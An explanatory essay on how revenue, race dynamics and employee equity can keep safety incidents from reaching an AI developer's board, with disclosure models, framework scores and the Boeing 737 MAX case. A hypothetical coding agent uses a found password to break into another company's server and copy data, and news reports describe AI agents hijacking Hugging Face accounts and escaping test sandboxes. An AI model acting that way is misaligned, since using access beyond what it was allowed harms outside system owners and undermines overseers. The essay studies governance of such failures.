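# How profit incentives and competition can distort what safety information reaches the board of an AI developer

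## How safety information reaches a board

A company's board of directors legally oversees it and can hire and dismiss its chief executive. Shareholders usually elect the directors. One or two may work at the company, but the rest have other jobs, meet a handful of times a year and leave managers to run the business. The directors of an AI developer can in principle stop a dangerous release, or replace a chief executive who insists on one, but only if they know about the danger. Most of what they know comes from managers and staff, some of whom stand to gain from a fast release, a lead over rivals or a higher share price.

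Directors depend on management for safety information because they rarely have staff of their own and do not read test logs. The chief executive's office usually prepares the papers for a meeting, and the managers whose work is under discussion usually present them.

Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. One of them is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which listed on the stock market in November 2026 and announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). This legal form widens what directors must consider but gives them no extra way to find out about recent test results.

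Telling the board is also different from telling a regulator or the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. Describing how a company uses its own models can reveal its workflow to competitors, and describing its safeguards can help someone evade them. The paper proposes short summaries for the public and fuller, confidential reports for regulators and trusted outsiders. Neither reason for secrecy applies much to directors, who must keep the company's secrets anyway and who, unlike the public, can order management to change course. The date a company publishes safety information therefore doesn't show when it told its board, which may have been briefed at once or may have found out only when the public did.

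### One incident in six steps

Suppose a developer is three weeks from launching a coding agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. During an overnight test, the agent finds a password in a file, uses it to enter another company's server and copies some data. Although nobody is hurt, this is a safety incident, meaning a failure of an AI system or safety process that caused or could have caused harm.

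Before a board can learn of a safety problem, someone has to notice it. A test may produce millions of lines of logs, and automated alerts will flag a behaviour only if someone has built them to detect it. Sometimes an outsider notices first. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher found evidence, months after the event, that agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had hijacked two user accounts at the AI repository Hugging Face as early as 13 May 2026. He says OpenAI failed to detect the probing at the time. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

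An engineer who sees the strange traffic still has to recognise it as serious. It looks a lot like the result of a badly configured test, which is what most strange traffic turns out to be. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, summarises OpenAI's own report on the later, larger break-in at Hugging Face. According to that summary, the company saw models escaping their sandbox, the sealed environment for tests, in late May and let the evaluation run. Commercial interest can influence how an engineer grades an incident without anyone lying. If a "high" severity grade would freeze the launch and a "medium" would not, an engineer who could defend either has a reason to pick "medium".

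The next step is escalation, in which the report passes from the person who noticed the problem to managers and then to directors. An engineer who escalates a problem may delay her colleagues' launch, and she may turn out to be wrong. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. By their account, the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. Fear can also keep people from reporting a problem at all. Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues, according to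 KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

Suppose an engineer clearly reports that a test agent used someone else's password to enter another company's server. Her manager has to shorten the report, and tells the vice-president that the agent "reached an external resource because of a configuration error". In the quarterly risk summary, this becomes "one environment issue, resolved". Each version is more or less true, but the last would alarm nobody. Economists have formal models of when people with a stake in the outcome gain by leaving things out, but someone who only wants a tidy summary can write the same sentence.

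The board's schedule can also delay the information. The next meeting is in seven weeks, a month after the launch. The chief executive could phone the directors tomorrow, but whether that happens depends on how the chief executive interprets a one-line summary. Otherwise the item waits for the meeting, where it may appear near the back of a long set of papers, after the budget and an acquisition.

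Finally, the directors have to question the report. The line "One environment issue, resolved" gives them little to ask about. A director with an engineering background might ask whose server it was, whether anyone told the owner, and whether the version now on sale can do the same thing. If nobody asks, the minutes will still show that the board received the report. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors are expected to set up a reporting system for central risks and act on its warnings, but a softened report may contain no warning to act on.

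### Three pressures on the people who report

The first pressure is revenue and fundraising. A delayed launch postpones sales, and bad news just before a funding round can lower the price investors pay. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* puts Anthropic's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $567 million (an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion, excluding stock pay and non-cash charitable gifts) and the proceeds of its listing and a concurrent private placement at $107 billion. In the weeks before such a sale, a manager has reason to hope that an incident turns out to be minor.

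Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster because it expects its rivals to do so. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, explain why this pressure may be unusually strong in AI. A company can use its best models for AI research, its scarcest and most valuable labour, so the leading company is best placed to extend its lead. They expect this dynamic, which they call "winner takes all", to give companies reasons to keep their most capable systems in-house and say little about them. This secrecy is aimed at rivals, but it may also leave fewer employees who know enough to raise an alarm, though that is an inference and Stix and colleagues do not measure it.

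Employee equity is shares, or rights to shares, that staff hold and whose value depends on the company's success. Staff normally earn them through vesting, in which the shares become fully theirs over several years, so anyone who leaves early loses part of the grant. Before a company is listed, staff can usually sell shares only through a tender offer, an organised sale to investors. After a listing they can sell on the market, subject to a lock-up, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes as an agreement not to sell for a fixed period. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold equity worth $232 billion, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each, though the holdings are surely very uneven. Directors can have the same interest. Gulf News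 reports that both employees and directors at Anthropic could sell up to 10% of their locked-up shares from the first day.

All three pressures have a counterweight. A company selling shares to the public risks lawsuits if it hides something material, so its lawyers have a reason to look for incidents. Staff who will hold shares for years lose more from a concealed failure that surfaces later than from a small one that surfaces now. The rules on selling shares also matter. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date well in advance, and many face a 60-day wait. One purpose of the plans is to let executives speak more openly to staff, since employees bound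 by a plan cannot quickly sell on what they hear. Those employees still have an interest in bad news staying quiet until their sale date.

### What a real case has to show

A motive is easy to find at any company with investors, so finding one doesn't show that it distorted what the board learned. Showing that requires establishing what managers or staff knew and when, what the directors received and when, and that money or competition caused the gap between the two.

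People often present evidence on one question as if it answered another. If the employees describe the OpenAI emails accurately, executives had a warning about monitoring and gave the release date as their reason for going ahead. Whether that date mattered because of revenue or because of rivals is a separate question. The emails also cannot establish what the directors saw, because they were between employees and executives. Board minutes can show that directors heard nothing, but they leave open whether anyone below the board knew anything.

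Four duller explanations also need ruling out.

- Nobody noticed. In that case the logs hold the event, but no alert, ticket or message mentions it before some later date.
- Nobody understood. Messages from the day itself treat the event as routine, and a competent person with no stake in the launch might have done the same.
- There was too much information. The full account did go to the board, on page 240 of the papers.
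- The directors were inattentive. They had a clear warning in front of them, and the minutes record no question and no follow-up.

In the last two, the report had already arrived, so a manager's wish to hide it cannot explain the failure, unless the manager deliberately put the information on page 240. The first two are harder to separate from commercial pressure. If a company assigns its engineers to the launch and understaffs its monitoring team, its staff will honestly miss problems, but commercial pressure may have shaped the budget.

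A written reason, such as a message in which someone asks to hold a finding until after a share sale, would be good evidence that commercial incentives distorted what the board was told. It would also be strong evidence if directors regularly received good news in full but bad news in a single line. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a developer that releases models and raises money every few months will have some commercial event close to almost any incident.

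### What developers promise in writing

Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy describing how the company will identify and manage severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%.

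One criterion covers regular risk reporting to senior management and the board, including the reports' format and frequency. The median score on it works out to 25%. Three other criteria relate to the six steps: whether the board has a committee overseeing risk decisions, whether the company has set procedures for incidents, and whether staff have protected ways to speak up.

| Developer | Risk reporting to management and board | Board risk committee | Incident procedures | Speaking up |
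|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

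The first column makes the developers' reporting to their boards look better than it is, because it counts reports to managers as well as reports to directors. OpenAI scores 75% for reports to its Safety Advisory Group, which advises management. Amazon promises to tell a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and legal counsel. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, sends results to a "Frontier AI Governance Board" of four of its own officers. Of the passages that Stelling and colleagues cite for this criterion, only Anthropic's names the board of directors as a recipient.

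These are mostly reports on what a model can do and which safeguards it has. None of the 65 criteria covers a promise to tell directors within a set time about an incident, such as an agent breaking into someone's server. OpenAI's high mark for a board committee is based on its Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports from management, but that power is most useful to directors who already suspect a problem. Anthropic comes closest to providing a way around management. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that executive's conduct to a director.

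A low score does not prove that a board is uninformed. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and a listed company such as Microsoft has board committees even if its AI policy doesn't mention them. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write G42's framework. Google DeepMind's score partly reflects a change of wording. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils, while the next referred only to an "appropriate governance function". High scores need the same caution, because a company can break a written promise. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them.

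## Why people with a financial stake may delay or trim a report

In the simplest economic model, hiding bad news from a board does not work. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why in 1981. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* describes a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If a box has no label, buyers can conclude it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Buyers assume the worst that the words allow, so the seller's best choice is to state the true number.

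The same logic applies when management, like the apple seller, chooses which safety test results to disclose. If directors know that management has tested a model but hear nothing about the results, they should assume the results were terrible. Trimming a report should fail for the same reason. If the risk summary reads "one environment issue, resolved", directors should assume the worst incident that fits those words. A manager who expects this will write the fuller version whenever the truth is milder. Economists call this pressure towards full disclosure "unravelling".

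Unravelling happens only when the audience can check the evidence and explaining it takes almost no effort. Test logs are fairly easy to check but can be hard to explain. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would need to teach a patient four years of medicine to convey his contribution to the study of ulcers. An engineer would have a milder version of this problem when explaining a sandbox escape to a board member who is a retired banker.

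The audience must also know that the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One of his answers is that outsiders often can't tell whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none.

### A worked example

Suppose the safety of a planned release is a number v, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Management holds verifiable evidence of v with probability p. Otherwise it has no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. The board rates the release at its expected safety, given what it has seen, and management wants the highest rating.

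The board gives a rating of v if management shows its evidence and t if management stays silent. The rating t is the same for every silent management because the board cannot tell them apart. Management therefore shows its evidence when v is above t and withholds it when v is below t.

To find t, consider the two ways in which silence can arise. With probability 1 − p management has no evidence, and the release has an average safety of 1/2. With probability pt management has evidence below t, and the average safety is t/2. The board's rating is the weighted average of the two:

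t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The value of t is about 0.41 when p = 0.5 and about 0.24 when p = 0.9. As p approaches 1, t falls to zero, which matches Grossman's result.

A board that refuses any release rated below 0.3 may still approve one with a true safety of 0.1 if the evidence is withheld. When p is 0.5, the board responds to silence by rating the release 0.41 and approves it. When p is 0.9, the board rates it only 0.24 and refuses it, although no director has seen the evidence.

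Better monitoring raises p, but it does not steadily reduce concealment. Management holds back bad evidence on a fraction pt of all releases, which is 21% when p is 0.5, 25% when p is 0.75 and 22% when p is 0.9. The fraction rises at first because more monitoring gives management more to hide. Monitoring has a larger effect on the chance that a silent management is hiding something, which rises from 29% at p = 0.5 to 68% at p = 0.9. Directors should therefore be more suspicious of silence when a company is well monitored.

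That only works if the directors know how good the monitoring is. Suppose a company raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 without telling them. They still rate a release at 0.41 when management reports nothing, and management now conceals evidence on 37% of releases instead of 21%. An audit can therefore help just by giving directors a dated list of the tests that staff ran, even if the auditor never grades a result. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye later modeled a company sold at auction and found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

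Managers may also choose not to run a test because they fear that a bad result, if hidden, would come out in a lawsuit or a leak. The worked example leaves out this risk, so an extra test there never hurts management, which can report a good result and hide a bad one.

The example assumes that directors draw the right inference from silence, which real directors may not do. If they infer nothing from it and rate the release at 0.5, management can hide everything below 0.5, however good the monitoring is.

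### When delay pays

Management is often deciding when to report, not whether to. *Not Only What But also When* extends Dye's model to two periods and two pieces of news. It uses the example of drug trials, where a company may have a result well before it has to publish and may learn something else in the meantime. A developer working on a fix for a safety problem is in a similar position, since reporting the problem together with its fix looks better than reporting the problem alone.

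A rough rule covers most cases. Delay pays when

G > d × L

where G is what the person gains by waiting, d is the chance that someone discovers the delay, and L is the loss from being caught, over and above the cost of reporting at once. Suppose that telling the board would put back a launch by three weeks and cost $20 million, and that being caught would cost an extra $300 million. Delay pays if the chance of discovery is below about 6.7%.

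The manager who decides what to report may stand to gain or lose very different amounts from the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of Disclosing News in Distressed Organizations* (2022) describes managers of failing firms who expect to leave before any penalty arrives, so they expect to lose little from it. The research it summarises found that managers issue fewer earnings forecasts as financial distress deepens. An AI developer with plenty of money can have the same problem if the manager plans to leave after the next vesting date.

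A rival's launch mainly raises G, because customers who choose a supplier this month may stay for years. It may also lower d if the people who would investigate are busy preparing the company's response. L can fall if the rival has an accident. According to Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo*, the finance professors Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer used a game-theoretic model to explain why executives hold back earnings warnings and "confess" when the whole market is doing badly. An AI company could similarly hold back bad news until another company's incident fills the news.

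A funding round gives a company reasons both to delay bad news and to disclose it. A company selling $10 billion of new shares loses $300 million if bad news takes 3% off the price, so G is large. Swedroe's *More On The Bad News Delay* reports a finding by Boehme, Fotak and May that companies delay bad surprises so that they can raise capital at a price that doesn't reflect them. But the investors' lawyers will ask about incidents before the investors pay, which raises d, and an investor who overpaid may sue, which raises L.

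Staff who sell their own shares can gain personally from delaying a report. An employee with the average Anthropic stake of about $44 million, who can sell a tenth of it on the first day, would lose about $220,000 on that sale if bad news had already cut the price by 5%. If the news comes out after the sale, the employee keeps the cash and loses less from the fall in price, unless a prosecutor can show that they knew about the incident and traded on it. The terms of employment can also discourage people from speaking. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, put former employees' vested equity at risk if they criticised the company.

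Most of these gains come from keeping news from investors or customers. But directors who learn of an incident may stop the launch or insist on telling investors, so a manager who wants to keep it from the market has a reason to keep it from the board too.

### How a race lowers caution

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build a transformative AI first. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

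In the simplest version no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

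s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

With μ = 1 and enmity (e) at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety.

Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk. In the same two-team race with full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. More competitors usually increase the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more entrants.

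This model does not include boards or incident reports, so it does not directly explain why a report fails to arrive. The most likely link is the monitoring budget, because p falls if a racing company cuts it. In the worked example, a drop in p from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the rating the board gives when it receives no report from 0.24 to 0.41.

The model assumes that safety always slows a team down and that only the winner matters. A reader commenting on the LessWrong page *ai arms race* objects that a system has to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. That seems right for coding agents, since few companies would buy one that damaged their servers. The argument is less reassuring about failures that customers never see.

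### Telling a strict board

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira describe a trade-off for a chief executive whose directors both advise and monitor her. If she tells them more, they can give her better advice, but they can also monitor her more closely and overrule her more easily. She may therefore tell an independent board less, because it monitors her harder. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board friendly to management, because the chief executive will tell it more.

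Safety incidents probably give a chief executive more reason to withhold information than the business decisions that Adams and Ferreira had in mind. A chief executive with hundreds of specialists has little use for the directors' advice on a sandbox failure, but the directors can still stop her launch. She might discuss an acquisition with them at length and leave the incident out. Friendlier directors would not obviously help, since they might hear about the incident and do nothing. Adams and Ferreira's model also assumes that the chief executive controls what directors learn, and internal reporting systems try to weaken that control.

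The motive in this model is control rather than money. A chief executive could withhold information from a strict board for the same reason at a charity with no shareholders or rivals. Showing that she hid an incident from the board therefore does not establish whether profit or competition played a part.

### Evidence from ordinary companies

Researchers can't see what managers privately know, so they have studied withheld bad news mostly through share prices. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) found that prices fall more on bad announcements than they rise on good ones. They reasoned that this would happen if managers leak good news early and hold back bad news, because investors would already know some of the good news when the company announced it but would learn the bad news all at once.

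Kothari and colleagues studied reactions to dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, measuring each by the share's abnormal return, which is its movement beyond what the market would predict. *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, notes that the gap between reactions to bad and good news narrowed after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule of 2000 that stopped companies from tipping off favoured investors. This supports the explanation that managers leak good news early. The review says the researchers also tested and rejected four rival explanations, but their method still assumes that investors draw rational inferences from what companies disclose. FinanceProfessor Blog (2006), commenting on an earlier draft, suggested that investors may simply react more strongly to losses than to gains.

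Mian, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, describe the earlier evidence as conflicting. They instead estimate managers' hidden bad news from unexplained short selling, in which traders bet that a share's price will fall. Companies with more unexplained short selling disclosed less bad news in their earnings guidance and in 8-K filings, which listed US companies use to report important events. This result is consistent with that of Kothari and colleagues, but it doesn't depend on the size of price reactions.

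This is decent evidence that managers of listed companies hold back bad news from investors, but it carries over only weakly to the boards of AI developers. Boards decide on dividend cuts themselves, so in those cases the directors knew before the market did. Companies also report earnings on a schedule and in an agreed unit, so investors know that a quarterly profit figure exists. It is easier to stay silent about a safety incident, such as an agent escaping a sandbox, because directors may not know that it happened.

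Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined 784 shareholder lawsuits over financial misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. They compared the stock options these companies gave ordinary employees with those given by a control group of companies. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price rises. Posner (2016) reports the main figures.

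| Options for ordinary employees | Share of company stock |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the violation | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during the violation | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Violation period, an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Violation period, no employee did | 2.44% |

Companies without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than companies with one. Their employees also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of the stock against 3.47%. Call and colleagues conclude that firms discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to stay quiet. They call their evidence "circumstantial" because they cannot observe why anyone spoke or kept silent. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) agrees that the evidence is largely circumstantial and finds it puzzling in several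 respects. One possible alternative explanation is that fast-growing companies grant many options and also have weaker controls.

Employees at AI developers can have far more money at stake than the ordinary staff in this sample. But inflated accounts raise the share price directly, whereas hiding a safety incident does so only if investors would have cared about it. Most of the lawsuits also predate the US programme that, since August 2011, has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected for securities violations. The study counts only complaints to regulators and the press, so an employee who made neither may still have told her manager, or even a director.

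Employees also keep quiet for reasons that have less to do with money. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees and found that 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen in a bad light. Forty interviews are too few to estimate a rate for any industry, but employees at an AI developer probably have the same fear, and it would keep people quiet even if nobody owned shares. *When Employees Speak Up*, a study of confidential witnesses in shareholder lawsuits, adds that these witnesses are mostly former employees and that employees often know only part of the story. An engineer who has seen one strange log may doubt that reporting it is worth the trouble.

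### How profit can favour early reporting

A company that cares only about profit still has good reasons to report early. One is the threat of lawsuits, and executives who sign the offer documents for a share sale may be personally liable. According to *The Effect of News*, research on disclosure before Kothari and colleagues mainly treated the risk of lawsuits as a reason to release bad news sooner.

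Large customers add to the pressure. A bank that lets a coding agent into its systems can demand prompt notice of breaches and compensation for damage. The second half of Grossman's paper covers products whose quality is hard to describe but whose failures are easy to see. The seller of such a product can promise to pay if it breaks, and buyers will assume that a seller offering less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them. A developer that has made this promise has to pay for its failures, so it wants to hear about them while they are still cheap to fix.

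Early warning can also be a sign of strength. In research on dividend cuts summarized by the CFA Institute (2015), some companies prepared investors before making the cut. Companies with low intrinsic value were much less likely to do so and suffered an adverse market reaction. Similarly, an AI developer that promptly reports a contained incident may persuade customers that it would report a serious one.

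Employee equity can also encourage reporting. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, list ways employees may suffer once misconduct comes out, including a falling share price, lower pay and a higher risk of layoffs. The employee in the earlier example gains $220,000 by staying quiet until she has sold a tenth of her $44 million stake, but she still holds $39.6 million in shares. A disaster that cut the share price by 40% would cost her about $15.8 million, so if her silence makes such a disaster even 1.4 percentage points more likely, she loses money on average. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) reports that outside monitors also appear to look harder at a company's accounts when ordinary employees receive large equity grants.

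Telling the board about an incident is also less financially risky than telling the market, because it need not move the share price. Managers who report an incident in writing protect themselves, because they can later show when they reported it and don't have to explain why they withheld it.

These arguments are strong when discovery is likely. An agent that breaks into another company's server leaves a victim with logs, so d is high and reporting early will usually be in the developer's financial interest. A near miss inside the developer's own systems may have no outside witness, in which case d is little more than the chance that an employee talks. The employee's calculation also changes, because a near miss may seem to add nothing to the risk of a disaster until one happens. A company could therefore be quick to report break-ins that outsiders can detect, while its directors hear very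 little about the failures that came before them.

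## Boeing and the 737 MAX, 2018 to 2021

The Boeing case is unusual because outsiders saw what the board had received before a disaster. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Shareholders then obtained minutes, presentations, and emails between the chief executive and the directors under a Delaware law that lets them demand a company's internal records. Like Boeing, several AI developers are incorporated in Delaware, so their directors have the same duty to oversee safety.

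### The oversight duty

Shareholders who think directors have harmed a company can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The rule for suits over poor oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Under later decisions, shareholders can win by showing that directors either made no real attempt to set up such a system or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

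For two decades almost every such claim failed, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave plaintiffs new hope. A 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard* (2019), the most important allegations were that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no procedure for bringing concerns to directors. Managers had also allegedly seen signs of possible contamination and not passed them on.

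The defendants answered that government inspectors regularly visited the plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the Delaware Supreme Court rejected this defense because complying with regulations does not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty does not depend on a stock market listing.

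These claims still rarely succeed, because shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. Bad faith here means that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Directors who honestly tried to run a reasonable system have fulfilled that duty, even if the system worked badly.

Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. A board normally decides whether its company sues anyone, so before shareholders can question witnesses, they must give specific reasons why the directors cannot fairly decide on a suit against themselves. Hogan Lovells' *Delaware Chancery Court Finds Boeing Board Oversight Allegations Satisfy Caremark Standards* describes oversight claims as "extremely difficult" to plead, though less so for shareholders who have already obtained the company's records.

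### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. The next month Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, which put new engines on the existing 737 and was faster and cheaper to develop than a replacement.

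The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could force the aircraft into a dive. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

### What staff knew and what directors received

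Some Boeing staff had seen signs of trouble before the first crash. In 2016 the 737's chief technical pilot messaged a colleague that MCAS was behaving wildly in a simulator. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that the workforce was exhausted and asked him to pause production.

Boeing's board had no regular way to hear about safety concerns, according to Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's September 2021 opinion on the shareholders' suit. The board had committees for subjects such as audit, finance and pay, but none for aircraft safety. Safety was not a regular agenda item, and no procedure required managers to report on it. Managers' reports dealt mainly with production, deliveries and costs, and the safety information in them was mostly favourable.

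Zurn's opinion also gives an account of the months between the crashes, when Dennis Muilenburg was chief executive.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nobody calls a board meeting. |
| Early November | Muilenburg sends directors his first message about the crash, about a week after it. |
| Mid-November | The Wall Street Journal reports that Boeing withheld information about MCAS. Muilenburg assures directors that the aircraft is safe. |
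| 23 November | Muilenburg holds a telephone briefing on the day after Thanksgiving. Attendance is optional. |
| Mid-December | The board holds its first regular meeting since the crash. |
| February 2019 | Directors discuss an internal investigation and postpone it while regulators carry out theirs. |
| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people. |

Before the Lion Air crash, staff had concerns that never reached the directors. The board had not asked for safety reports, so nobody needed to suppress one. After the crash, every director knew that a new aircraft had crashed, and newspapers were reporting a possible cause. But the directors relied on Muilenburg to explain it, and he treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. They accepted his assurances when they could have hired their own engineers to examine MCAS.

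Muilenburg may have known more than he told the board. He told the Senate in October 2019 that he had learned before the second crash that messages like the technical pilot's existed, and that he had left the matter to Boeing's lawyers. His testimony does not establish that he understood what the messages said about MCAS when he was reassuring the board.

### How far competition explains the gap

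There is good evidence that commercial pressure affected what Boeing told its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training before flying the MAX. The FAA decided what training pilots needed, and a fuller account of MCAS might have led it to require simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

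Pierson's account suggests similar pressure inside the factory. He told a House committee in 2019 that when he said the military would stop work over smaller safety concerns, the head of the 737 programme replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing called any link between Pierson's concerns and the crashes unfounded. His concerns were about factory conditions, while investigators of both crashes focused on MCAS.

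There is much less evidence about why the directors heard so little. No message made public in the case shows Muilenburg deciding to withhold information from them to protect sales. Competition with Airbus may explain why management's reports focused so heavily on production and costs, but a company without a serious rival could also have neglected to set up a safety committee. Commercial pressure also doesn't explain why directors asked so few questions after the first crash, unless they shared management's wish to keep the aircraft flying.

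### The ruling and the settlement

In 2021, Zurn allowed the shareholders to pursue their claim that the directors had both failed to set up a safety reporting system and ignored the warning of the Lion Air crash. She dismissed the claim against the company's officers. At that stage a judge takes well-pleaded allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour, so the ruling did not establish that any director had acted in bad faith.

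The directors objected in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the court had only part of the record. They expected the full record to support them, including complete transcripts of remarks by David Calhoun, a director who later became chief executive. Calhoun had said publicly that the board responded quickly to the first crash, but the records contradicted him.

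The case settled in November 2021, so no trial tested either account. Zurn gave the terms in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), her opinion in a later case. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to several changes:

- an independent board committee on aerospace safety, with regular reports to it and to the full board
- a product safety organisation reporting to both the chief engineer and that committee
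- at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety
- separate people as chief executive and chair of the board.

The settlement was about 1% of the more than $20 billion that the crisis had cost Boeing. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), Joel Friedlander, the shareholders' lawyer, explained that the shareholders had accepted it because the directors' insurance came to $550 million, more than the most plausible defendants could pay on their own. The insurers would fund the settlement, so the directors had much less at stake personally than its size suggests.

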